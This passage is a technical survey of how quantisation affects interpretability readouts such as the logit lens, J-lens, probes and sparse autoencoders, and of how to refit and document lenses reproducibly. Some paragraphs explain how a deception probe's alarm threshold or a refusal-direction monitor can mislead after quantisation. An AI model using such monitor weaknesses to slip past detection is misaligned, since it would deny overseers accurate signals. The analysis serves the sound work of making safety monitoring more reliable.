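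This error is surprisingly small. When Chen and colleagues quantised a version of the model with random weights, the individual matrices were just as accurate, but the final relative error was 6.7 times as large. Training somehow made the network resistant to quantisation errors, although no such errors occurred during training.

They explain this with an exact identity. Let e be the error that a layer inherits and d the error in what the layer adds. Then

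`‖e + d‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d‖² + 2 e · d`

If d points partly against e, the last term is negative and the total grows slowly or shrinks. For example, an inherited error of (3, 0) and a new error of (−1, 1) add up to (2, 1), so the squared length falls from 9 to 5. This term cancelled about half of the newly added squared error over the first 48 layers of the trained model, but it was close to zero in the random model.

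Chen and colleagues tested this by altering the errors added in layers 17 to 48 so that they no longer opposed the errors inherited from earlier layers. The final relative error rose to 2.94 times its normal size. The cancellation comes almost entirely from how a layer responds to a disturbed input, not from the rounding of that layer's own weights. Chen and colleagues found similar cancellation in OLMo and Gemma models and with several quantisation methods.

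In the trained model, the relative error stopped rising in the later layers, so reading a late layer is less risky than it would be if errors simply added up from layer to layer. But these averages leave out about 0.28% of token positions, where the quantised model's vector had a very different length from the original. A lens applied at one of those positions could give a badly wrong readout even when the average error is low.

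### Strong tokens mostly keep their rank

Most of the error rotates the residual stream rather than changing its length. At the input to the unembedding, the vector turned by about 12.5° on average, but its angle to a typical token's row in W_U changed by only 0.16°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, rotating a vector in an arbitrary direction usually has little effect on its angle to any particular row.

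For a small rotation α, measured in radians, Chen and colleagues derive the expected relative change in a token's score as

`α · |tan θ| · μ`

Here θ is the angle between the token's row and the vector, and μ is about 1/90 for this model. With a rotation of 12.5°, the score of a token at 70° should change by about 0.7%, and the score of one at 88° by about 7%. Higher-ranked tokens tend to have smaller angles, so their scores change less in relative terms.

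Ranks, however, depend on the absolute gaps between scores. If the two rows have equal length, their scores change by nearly the same absolute amount, because sin 70° is 0.94 and sin 88° is 1.00. The stronger token is more likely to keep its rank because fewer tokens have scores close to its own.

The quantised and original models shared 84% to 89% of their top ten output tokens, depending on the dataset. The top token changed at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, whereas moving a bfloat16 model to another GPU should change it at roughly 0.2% to 0.5%. A tolerance based on repeated runs of one model is therefore much too strict for comparing that model with its 4-bit version. Chen and colleagues didn't read middle layers with a lens, so these figures apply only to the final layer. A lens readout with many near ties would change more often.

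Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read the middle layers of DeepSeek V3 while it added two facts after ten filler dots, first in 4-bit AWQ form and then in FP8. Their appendix shows that both versions come from the same release, DeepSeek-V3-0324, so a difference between them isn't due to further training. FP8 is the model's native format, so the comparison is between 4 and 8 bits, with no 16-bit reference.

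| Readout, on questions the model answered correctly | 4-bit AWQ | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts among the top two numbers | 34.0% | 28.6% |
| Both facts among the top ten numbers | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| Both facts named by the Sonnet judge in its top two | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| Both facts named by the Sonnet judge in its top ten | 93.0% | 95.2% |

The 4-bit version did better on one of the strict measures and worse on the other. The 4-bit figures come from 244 questions. If the FP8 figures come from about as many, and the two sets are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the 5.4-point difference in the first row runs from about 3 points in favour of FP8 to 14 points in favour of 4-bit. The top-ten scores are nearly identical, so the difference in the top two probably comes from small changes in order.

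The readouts for the first fact and the sum each peaked at the same position in the 4-bit and FP8 versions, but the readout for the second fact peaked four positions later in FP8. In the 4-bit version, the two stable peaks were at tokens with a distinct role (the "Filler:" label and the answer position), while the second fact's peak was at one of the dots. Neighbouring dots probably have similar readouts, so a small change could move the peak from one dot to another. Without an interval for the peak's position, a shift of four positions is weak evidence that the model stores the fact elsewhere.

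### Emotion vectors and the text they come from

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reported a much less reassuring result with a milder form of quantisation. It compared float16 and INT8 versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote stories for 20 emotions. Jeong took the middle layer's activation halfway through each story, averaged these activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average for neutral stories.

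This gives 20 vectors, and the similarity matrix holds the cosine similarity of each of the 190 pairs. Jeong then computed the Spearman rank correlation between the float16 and INT8 similarities. The correlation is 1 if quantisation keeps the pairs in the same order from most to least similar, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Rank correlation can drop a lot when the values are close together. Suppose three pairs have similarities of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 in float16, and 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59 in INT8. No value changes by more than 0.02, but the first two pairs swap ranks, so the rank correlation is only 0.5.

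| What differs between the two sets of vectors | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Float16 or INT8 | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Eight implementation choices | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Reading prepared passages or writing stories, both in float16 | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Reading in float16 or writing in INT8 | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The eight implementation choices include the prompts, the number of samples, the layer and whether the code used the chat template. Changing them altered the result more than quantisation did. The paper's text describes one of the two setups in this row as INT8, but a figure caption says float16. The caption is probably right, because INT8 would make this comparison identical to the one in the first row.

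Jeong's conclusion that INT8 removes most of Mistral's emotion structure is doubtful, because the float16 story vectors themselves seem noisy. They agree less well with Mistral's float16 reading vectors (0.091) than the INT8 story vectors do (0.409). If INT8 had destroyed the structure, the float16 story vectors should have been the closer match. In the same paper, vectors from reading prepared passages correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 between different models, with the highest value for two generations of Llama.

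The method has two likely sources of noise. First, each version of a model wrote its own stories, so the two versions read different text, and small changes in activations can substantially change a story. Second, Jeong collected ten stories from each of five templates, always taking the most likely next token. If the prompts for one template were identical, its ten stories would be nearly identical, leaving about five distinct texts per emotion. None of the four comparisons repeats the float16 run with fresh stories, so it is unclear how far the correlation would fall without quantisation.

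Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, avoided the problem by running each version of a model on the same prepared pairs of texts. Like Jeong, they read the middle layer, and their four models included the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that Jeong used. For each number format, they computed steering vectors for sentiment and reasoning length by averaging the difference in activations between contrasting texts. The cosine similarity between a quantised model's vector and the float16 model's vector was 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4.

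These figures suggest that rounding alone could explain little of Jeong's result. Suppose INT8 rotated every emotion vector as far as the worst case here, a cosine similarity of 0.989, and in unrelated directions. In Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, the similarity between two vectors would shrink by about 2% and otherwise change by only about 0.003. Unless nearly all pairs of emotions were equally similar, the ranking of pairs by similarity would hardly change. Emotion vectors may be more sensitive to quantisation than sentiment vectors, but the different stories are a simpler explanation. Running Jeong's comparison on fixed text would settle the question.

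### Weak features blur first

Duan studied a readout with thousands of outputs, including many weak ones. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the activation. The encoder computes

`z = σ(W_E h + b_E)`

where σ sets weak values to zero. In the best case, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a type of word.

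Duan took an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and left it unchanged. Duan then ran the same 500,000 tokens through the original and quantised models. For each of the 7,144 features that were active often enough to measure, Duan computed the correlation between the feature's values in the two models. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was from 0.5 to 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

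| Bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, improved at 7 bits even though nearly a fifth of the features had degraded. With longer contexts, it also improved at 6 bits. Checking perplexity alone could therefore miss changes that matter to a readout.

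The damage at 6 bits is milder than the 48.7% figure suggests. The average correlation was 0.891, just under the cutoff, so many features counted as degraded may have changed only slightly. The perplexity figures are also erratic, since the 7-bit model scored better than both the 8-bit model and the original. Differences of a few per cent in either direction are probably weak evidence about the model's quality.

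Stronger features were much more likely to survive. At 6 bits, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak value survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This may be partly because the encoder sets values below a cutoff to zero. If the cutoff is 1.0 and quantisation lowers a value from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature drops to zero, while the same loss barely affects a value of 20.

Duan also compared quantisation with pruning, which sets small weights to zero. At about the same perplexity, the two methods affected mostly the same features, and the rank correlation between their damage scores was 0.98. A feature's vulnerability therefore depends more on the feature than on the compression method.

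Coarser measures show less change. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared neurons in the first, middle and last layers of 16-bit models with those in 8-bit and 4-bit (NF4) versions. The share of "dead" neurons, whose output stays near zero across a whole dataset, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, it was 23.35% at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 and 23.43% at 4. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to an answer varied more. In Mistral 7B, it was 1,487 at 16 bits, 1,479 at 8 and 1,113 at 4, while in Phi-2 it rose from 966 at 16 bits to 1,154 at 8 and 1,104 at 4.

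Singh and Sajjad conclude that quantisation causes no drastic change. But neuron counts can stay the same while the neurons being counted change, so this is weak evidence that a probe relying on particular neurons would still work after quantisation.

### Model size and quantisation method

The results disagree partly because some tests rank a few strong tokens while others compare whole sets of features. Strong tokens and strong features survive quantisation in both Chen and colleagues' results and Duan's, and a test that includes thousands of weak features will find more damage. This difference explains Jeong's result less well, because Bhandari and Wade's vectors also summarise many dimensions and hardly changed.

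DeepSeek V3's size, 671 billion parameters, may not be the reason it did so well, since Bhandari and Wade found stable vectors in models with 7 to 9 billion, including the two models in which Jeong found large changes. In Duan's study, the larger model kept fewer features at 6 bits. Gemma-2-2B kept 51.3%, while Pythia-70M, which is about 30 times smaller, kept 62.4%. The two models had different autoencoders, so this doesn't show that size is harmful, but it doesn't support the idea that larger models are safer.

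The number of bits can't explain the disagreement between studies either. Jeong found large changes with INT8, while Brauer and colleagues found small ones between FP8 and 4 bits. Within Duan's study and within Bhandari and Wade's, fewer bits caused larger changes.

The quantisation method also matters. Duan's 4-bit version uses one scale factor per row, and its perplexity rose by 46%. In Chen and colleagues' work, NVFP4 increased loss by 0.019 to 0.040 nats, which raises perplexity by only 2% to 4%. The models also differ, so the method doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a readout that fails in one 4-bit version may work in another.

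Rounding the activations can do more harm than rounding the weights. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) tested models that turn text into vectors for search. Rounding activations to 8 bits added about as much error as rounding weights to 4 bits, and much more than rounding weights to 8. A system with 8-bit weights and activations therefore changed the search results more than one that rounded only the weights, to 4 bits. The label "INT8" can mean that only the weights are 8-bit or that the activations are too.

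*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) gives a more extreme example. At an average of three bits per activation value, protecting the directions that mattered most for perplexity lowered perplexity from 1,311 to 324, but accuracy on induction (continuing a repeated pattern) was still only 0.7%. Rotating the activations before rounding, which spreads large values over many coordinates, lowered perplexity to 33 and raised accuracy to 98%. When the study also rounded activations in all later layers, at an average of four bits, the rotated version still scored 97% on induction but only 53% on retrieval, so a format that preserves one readout can badly damage another in the same model.

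### Moving a readout or refitting it

Someone with a probe or lens for the original model can apply it unchanged to the quantised model (transfer) or fit a new one on the quantised model (refitting). Duan's results are about transfer, so a feature that the old autoencoder can't find might still be in the activations, and a new autoencoder might recover it. Bhandari and Wade tested refitting and left transfer for later work. The hallucination probes that peaked in the middle layers were also fitted on quantised models, so they show that probes fitted this way can work, but not that probes fitted on the original models would transfer.

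Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, compared reusing an old fit with refitting on the quantised model, though for steering rather than readouts. He fitted rules for editing activations to make Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B write less toxic text. Refitting a rule on the NF4 model changed its average edit by 11% to 13% of the edit's length, and refitting on the INT8 model changed it far less. But the reused rule did not leave significantly more toxicity than the refitted one. The 95% intervals allow for extra toxicity of at most 14% of what remains after simple steering with one vector. In one variant of the rule, changing the random seed for the clustering step changed the average edit as much as NF4 did, so part of the difference between an old fit and a new one may not come from quantisation.

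The closest comparison for sparse autoencoders uses pruning. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder trained on the original model performed only slightly worse on the pruned model than one trained on the pruned model itself. On one measure for Gemma's attention output, the autoencoder trained on the original model scored higher, at 0.852 against 0.824.

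No published study appears to compare transferring a linear probe, tuned lens or J-lens to a quantised model with refitting it on that model. Brauer and colleagues fitted their J-lens on the 4-bit version of DeepSeek V3 and had no J-lens from another version to compare it with.

For a probe, transfer can fail in a way that is easy to repair. If quantisation changes the activation by Δh, the score becomes

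`w · h + b + w · Δh`

The average of w · Δh shifts every score equally, and only its variation from text to text adds noise. Suppose that a probe gives three deceptive texts scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, gives three honest ones −2.0, −1.5 and −1.0, and raises an alarm above zero. If quantisation lowers every score by 1.2, the probe misses two of the three deceptive texts. AUROC is still perfect because every deceptive text still scores higher than every honest one. A researcher should therefore check the error rate at the actual threshold as well as AUROC, and reset the threshold on the quantised model if necessary.

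The score can shift without a change in the model's behaviour. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) looked at the direction in the activations that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. The activations moved along this direction in two models whose refusals changed after 4-bit quantisation, but also in versions whose refusals hadn't changed. A monitor that reads this direction could therefore report a change in safety where there is none.

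If only the weights are quantised, a researcher can refit a J-lens by converting the rounded weights back to float32 and computing derivatives as usual. If the model also rounds activations, the exact derivative is zero almost everywhere, because a rounded value stays constant until it jumps to the next level. Software usually avoids this by differentiating as if rounding left its input unchanged. The resulting J describes a smoothed version of the model, so a finite-difference check with a very small step can fail even when the code is correct.

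A researcher can check whether a lens needs refitting by fitting one lens on each version of the model and testing both lenses on both sets of activations, using the same tokens and known-answer prompts.

| | Activations from the original model | Activations from the quantised model |
|---|---|---|
| Lens fitted on the original model | Reference score | Transfer score |
| Lens fitted on the quantised model | Checks the new fit | Refitted score |

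If the transfer score is low but the refitted score matches the reference, the old lens no longer suits the quantised model's activations. If both scores are low but the new lens works on the original activations, the quantised model's activations have probably lost the information or encode it differently.

A further control is to add random errors to the original weights, matched in size to the rounding errors. The refusal study did this and found that whether refusals rose or fell depended on the particular rounding error, not just on its size. If random errors lower the transfer score as much as quantisation does, the lens is probably sensitive to any error of that size, and switching to another 4-bit method with equally large errors is unlikely to help.

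## Refitting and pinning a lens so that a readout can be reproduced

Comparing an old lens with a refitted one is fair only if both fits used the same settings, and you can't tell the settings from a lens's name. The definition of the J-lens leaves several choices open, and each choice gives a different matrix for the same model. For example, "the J-lens for Qwen3-8B" could mean the file described in *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, which was fitted on 1,000 passages of web text, or the lens in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which was fitted on 24 passages of chain-of-thought text (a model's written reasoning).

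Projects that claim to follow Anthropic's recipe use different settings. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection for eight models, calls its recipe "paper-faithful" but uses 25 prompts and skips the first four tokens of each. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also claims to use the original recipe, with 1,000 prompts and 16 skipped tokens. Gurnee and colleagues themselves used 1,000 prompts and describe skipping the first tokens as a variation that brought no meaningful improvement.

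### What the cards leave out

The table compares the cards for eight sets of lens files. The sets include *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct*, and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, which is for a model with about 950 billion parameters. Two unrelated sets are both titled *jspace lenses*, but the table's second column distinguishes them. WikiText contains Wikipedia articles, FineWeb contains web pages, and the Pile contains many kinds of text. A dash means the card omits the setting.

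| Card | Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Tokens skipped | Target layer | Number format | Model revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | Qwen3-8B | 1,000, FineWeb | Up to 128 | 16 | Final | bfloat16 | – |
| *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* | Olmo 3 7B | 25, Pile | Up to 128 | 4 | Second-to-last | – | Given |
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | Eight models | 25, Pile | – | 4 | Second-to-last | – | – |
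| *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25, Pile | Up to 128 | 4 | Second-to-last | FP8 and FP4 weights | – |
| *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* | Inkling | 250, WikiText | 128 | – | Final | NVFP4 weights, bfloat16 arithmetic | – |
| *jspace lenses* | Four Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B | 75 or 100, WikiText | – | – | – | bfloat16 | Given |
| *jspace lenses* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000, corpus not named | – | – | Final | – | – |
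| *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Number not given, WikiText | – | – | – | – | – |

The last two rows both include a lens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the two lenses gave different readouts, the cards would be little help in finding out why. Some missing settings may be defaults of the fitting code, but a user can look those up only if they know which version the author ran. The eight-model collection avoids this problem because each of its files contains the code's commit (the identifier of an exact version) and the full configuration.

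Listing a revision doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. The loading example on the Gemma 4 card doesn't pass the listed revision to the download function, so anyone who copies the example gets whatever version of the model is current that day.

### How the text changes the matrix

A J-lens averages over many contexts, so it depends on which contexts the corpus contains. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For a direction v of length 1 in the residual stream, they write

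`‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)`

Here, a is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on the target layer. The factor ρ_τ measures how well the effects agree across later positions, and ρ_c measures how well they agree across contexts. Both factors lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a nudge along v raises one output coordinate by 1 in ordinary prose and lowers it by 1 in computer code. A lens fitted only on prose correctly gives that coordinate a value of 1. The correct value drops to 0.5 if a quarter of the corpus is code, and to zero if half is code.

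Prompt length also matters because it limits how many later tokens an effect is summed over. An effect that starts at 0.5 on the next token and halves with each later token adds up to about 1 over either 16 or 128 tokens. A constant effect of 1 per token adds up to 16 over 16 tokens and 128 over 128. Longer prompts therefore give more weight to lasting features, such as a document's topic, than to short-lived ones, such as the type of the current word. Gurnee and colleagues do not report testing prompt length.

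They did test the number of prompts, from 1 to 1,000. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and adding more helped only modestly. According to the *jacobian-lens* README, a lens fitted on about 100 prompts is usable. In the failed replication on GPT-2, increasing the number of sequences from 30 to 150 changed little. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* compared five fits of a lens for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images. The broad difference between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and the pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000.

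These tests measure average performance or overall structure, which can stay the same while the matrix changes. *JLD* (2026) shows this for an image model, where a Jacobian lens helps to measure how similar two pictures look. The subspaces picked out by a lens fitted on ten images and one fitted on 100 had an overlap of only 0.877, where 1 means identical, yet both of the study's development scores changed by less than 0.002. Anyone who wants to read individual words from a lens therefore needs to compare the words themselves.

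### Skipped tokens and the target layer

The number of skipped tokens had a far larger effect in the GPT-2 replication than the number of sequences. With no tokens skipped, the J-lens's median rank for the model's next token, averaged over early layers, was 8,320. Skipping 16 tokens lowered it to 1,937, and skipping 32 lowered it to 408. (The logit lens was still better at every layer.)

Gurnee and colleagues found that skipping tokens hardly helps in a much larger model, but they mainly scored intermediate concepts instead of the next token. The first token of a prompt often has unusually large activations, which may distort the average more in GPT-2. Until someone runs both scores on both kinds of model, testing this setting on each new model is safer than copying it from another.

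Two more choices about positions matter, and the Olmo project got both wrong at first. The first is whether to include a prompt's last token. That token can affect no later token, so its only target is itself, and including it adds a matrix close to the identity. The second is the order of averaging, which matters when prompts differ in length. If one prompt has 20 usable positions and another has 120, averaging within each prompt first gives them equal weight, while pooling all positions gives the longer one six times as much.

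The choice of target layer made little difference on Sonnet 4.5, where Gurnee and colleagues recovered slightly more intermediate concepts by targeting the second-to-last layer instead of the final one. It mattered much more in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, which studies models that run the same layers several times. A lens that targeted the model's final state failed as a readout, so the paper fits separate lenses to the end of individual loops.

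The target layer might also explain why Brauer and colleagues' J-lens for DeepSeek V3 raised the scores of all number tokens together through much of the network. Refitting that lens with a different target layer would test this, but there appears to be no published comparison.

### How the code computes the derivatives

Two fits can use the same prompts, positions and target and still differ because they take derivatives differently. *R-lens*, a forum post, changes only the rules for the backward pass, so the model's activations and outputs stay the same. One of the changed rules treats the scaling factor inside each normalisation layer as a constant. In most of the models tested, the changed lens placed intermediate concepts in the top ten more often than the ordinary J-lens did. It had no advantage in the smallest standard model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model.

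An exact fit is also expensive. Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and each one needs its own backward pass for every prompt, although software can batch them. The second *jspace lenses* collection in the table uses 32 random projections instead, with a method called the Hutchinson estimator. In its usual form, the code draws a vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. One backward pass gives zᵀJ, and multiplying this by z gives an estimate of J that is correct on average, because z zᵀ averages to the identity. With m such vectors in d dimensions, the typical error relative to the size of J is

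`√((d − 1) / m)`

For d = 3,584 and m = 32, the error is 10.6 times the size of the matrix. The error over 1,000 prompts depends on whether each prompt gets new random vectors, which the card doesn't specify. If so, the fit uses 32,000 vectors and, ignoring differences between prompts, the error falls to about 33% of the matrix's size. This error is spread over thousands of directions, so it typically changes the cosine similarity between J h and any one token's row of W_U by only 1/√32,000, or about 0.006. If all prompts share the same 32 vectors, the change is about 0.18, which would ruin most readouts.

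Adding up the matrices from all prompts in a low-precision format can cause further error. In bfloat16, a running sum of ones stops growing at 256, so an entry that equals 1 for every prompt would average 0.256 after 1,000 prompts. The Inkling fit avoided this by accumulating in float32. If a card lists only "bf16", readers can't tell whether the sum was kept in float32.

### Test results from a different file

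The Qwen3-8B card lists more settings than most, but its test results come from a different lens than the one offered for download. The author used a pilot lens fitted on 100 prompts for the boot-shaped-country reading and a set of layer-by-layer measurements, then released a final lens fitted on 1,000 prompts. The author discloses this on the card and suggests rerunning the tests on the final lens.

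The pilot and final lenses are probably similar, but the published results are less useful as a reference because they come from the pilot. On 32 test prompts, the pilot lens's top token matched the model's 1.4% of the time at layer 9 and 14.4% at layer 27. Someone who downloads the final lens and gets 17% at layer 27 can't tell whether the difference comes from the extra fitting prompts or from a bug in their own pipeline.

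The card also suggests layers 9 to 27 as the range with meaningful readouts. A layer qualifies if its kurtosis (how strongly a few tokens stand out) is at least half the highest value and its top-token match is at least 0.5. The second threshold must mean 0.5%, since no layer's match is near 50%. Kurtosis ranges from 0.94 to 1.61, so every layer in the file qualifies. The suggested range, which comes from the pilot, is therefore just the range of layers the author fitted.

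The final fit ran as four blocks of 250 prompts, which the author then merged. Publishing the four blocks as well would have let anyone measure how much the lens depends on the prompts used to fit it. The Inkling project publishes both halves of its lens fit, each fitted on 125 prompts.

### Measuring the noise in a fit

A refit test shows how much a lens changes when only the prompts change:

1. Draw two sets of prompts from the same corpus, with no document in common, and fit a lens on each with identical settings.
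2. Compare the two matrices at every layer.
3. Apply both lenses to the same saved activations. At every layer, record the overlap between their top ten tokens and the difference in rank for each known concept.
4. Merge the two lenses for actual use and keep the disagreement between them as the error bar.

The second step needs care, because every J contains a large identity part, which comes from the residual stream passing through the layers unchanged. Two lenses share this part even if they have nothing else in common. For a direction v of length 1, suppose that everything the layers add also has length 1 and is unrelated between two models. Each result is then v plus an unrelated vector of the same length, and their cosine similarity is

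`1 / (√2 · √2) = 0.5`

The Olmo project measured 0.509 between a fully trained model and one with random weights, and 0.008 after subtracting the identity part. A lens that averages over position pairs has a smaller identity part, so the researcher has to subtract a smaller multiple of the identity.

Two Olmo lenses fitted on separate sets of 25 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.9870. If each lens is the true average plus independent noise, and r is the size of the noise relative to the true average, then

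`cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + r²)`

This gives an r of about 11%. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so r would be about 6% with 100 prompts and 2% with 1,000. These estimates are optimistic because the Jacobians of single prompts are sometimes heavy-tailed, as Gurnee and colleagues note, so a few prompts can dominate the average. The Olmo card also doesn't specify whether the 0.9870 was computed before or after subtracting the identity part.

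This error bar makes other differences easier to judge. Olmo lenses from two checkpoints 1,814 training steps apart, late in training, had a similarity of 0.9735. That is lower than 0.9870, so the model probably did change a little. When the project's code used the wrong hook point, its similarity to a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B was 0.96, compared with 0.9984 after the code was corrected. The error bar comes from a different model, but it suggests that 0.96 was too low to dismiss as noise.

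The difference between two lenses fitted on separate sets of prompts also gives an error bar for readouts. If "Italy" ranks fourth with one lens and ninth with the other, a move from fifth to eighth after fine-tuning is no evidence that the model changed. One pair of lenses gives only one such difference, so it helps to split the prompts into four sets and fit a lens on each, which gives six pairs.

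Some common measures of stability can't replace this test. The Inkling project compared its two halves with CKA, which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities among themselves, and got a median of 0.997. But if two lenses were identical except that all of one lens's vectors had been rotated in the same way, CKA would still be 1, even though the rotated lens would rank the wrong words first.

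*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* measures how far the running average moves as prompts are added, and reports a final shift of about 0.005 for its Qwen lens. The shift is small partly because the nth prompt has a weight of only 1/n. If a single-prompt matrix typically differs from the true average by as much as the size of that average, the 1,000th prompt moves the running average by about 0.1%, but the running average is still off by about 1/√1,000, or 3%.

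To test a setting such as the number of skipped tokens, the researcher should fit both versions of the lens on the same prompts, so that most of the sampling noise cancels in the comparison. Repeating this on a second set of prompts shows whether the effect is consistent.

A refit test measures only the noise from sampling prompts. The original and refitted lenses come from the same code and corpus, so they share any bug in the code and any bias in the text.

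### Refitting a probe

Probes need a similar test. The researcher splits the labelled examples in half, keeping texts from the same source or template together, and trains one probe on each half. The researcher then runs both probes on a separate test set. The error bar is the share of test examples that the two probes label differently.

Comparing the probes' weights can be misleading. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal in the training data. A probe with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) then give identical scores, although the cosine similarity of their weights is zero. They disagree only on new text where the coordinates differ. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can remove this ambiguity. With a penalty on the sum of squared weights, the best choice is (0.5, 0.5).

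The strength of the penalty also affects the scores. If a linear rule separates the training examples perfectly, the weights of a probe without a penalty keep growing as long as training continues. Making the weights five times as large turns a score of 1 into 5 and a probability of 0.73 into 0.99. The predicted labels and the AUROC stay the same, but the example now triggers an alarm set at 0.9.

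The random seed shouldn't matter for a penalised linear probe that has finished training, because there is only one best solution. A small neural network can reach different solutions from different starting points, so the researcher should train it with several seeds and report the spread.

### What to write down

A pinned lens is a file that someone else can identify exactly and use in the same way. This takes a manifest, a short record stored next to the file. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* sets a good example. For its J-lens for Minerva-7B, it gives the dated copy of Italian Wikipedia, the sampling method, the random seed and when the fit finished. It also specifies that the code drew 1,000 sequences but fitted the lens on only the first 100, which would otherwise be easy to get wrong.

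The sample manifest below is for the final Qwen3-8B lens. The repository's metadata file may already contain some of the entries in the last column.

| Entry | Given on the card | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| Lens file | File name, 1,000-prompt fit | File hash and repository revision |
| Model | Qwen/Qwen3-8B | Revisions of the model and tokenizer |
| Text | FineWeb sample, four blocks of 250 prompts with their starting points | Revision of the dataset |
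| Positions | Up to 128 tokens, first 16 skipped | Use of the last token, order of averaging |
| Layers | Output of nine listed layers, target layer 35 | Nothing |
| Derivatives | Follows Anthropic's reference code | Exact or random estimator, any changed gradient rules |
| Number format | bfloat16 | Format of the running sum |
| Software | PyTorch 2.13.0 | Commit of the fitting code, transformers version |
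| Reference outputs | Readings from the pilot lens | Token IDs, activations and scores for the final lens |
| Refit error | Nothing | Disagreement between the four blocks |

The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if even one byte does. It is worth checking before opening the file, because some lens files use a format that can run code when loaded. The example on the eight-model card switches off PyTorch's protection against this. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one its author published, so the user still has to trust the author.

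The reference outputs are for checking everything else. On a new machine, the user first applies the lens to the saved activations and compares the results with the reference outputs, which tests the lens code. They then run the model on the saved token IDs and compare the new activations with the saved ones. Both comparisons need a tolerance, because another GPU may round differently.

Pinning the code is especially important for J-lenses because Anthropic doesn't maintain its reference implementation or accept contributions, so nobody there will repair it when the libraries it depends on change. For example, the Qwen3-8B fit reads a layer's output as the first item of a tuple, while *JLence* notes that version 5 of the transformers library returns a plain tensor. With a plain tensor, taking the first item would select only the first prompt in the batch. Users should therefore keep their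 own copy of the code, record the library versions, and repeat the exact checks after every upgrade.

Unmaintained code also leads people to write their own versions, and these can have the same name. *JLence* and Anthropic's code are both Python packages called `jlens`, but one averages over position pairs and the other sums over targets. A manifest that lists only `jlens` therefore identifies neither the code nor the scale of the matrix.

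A complete manifest makes a readout repeatable, but the readout can still be wrong. If the Olmo project had pinned one of its four faulty lenses, every user would have reproduced its faulty readouts, and the comparison with the stored reference outputs would have passed. The reference outputs should therefore come from a pipeline that has already passed the exact checks, the known-answer tests and the controls. If someone later finds a bug, the corrected lens should be a new file with its own hash, and the old file should stay available so that others can check earlier results.
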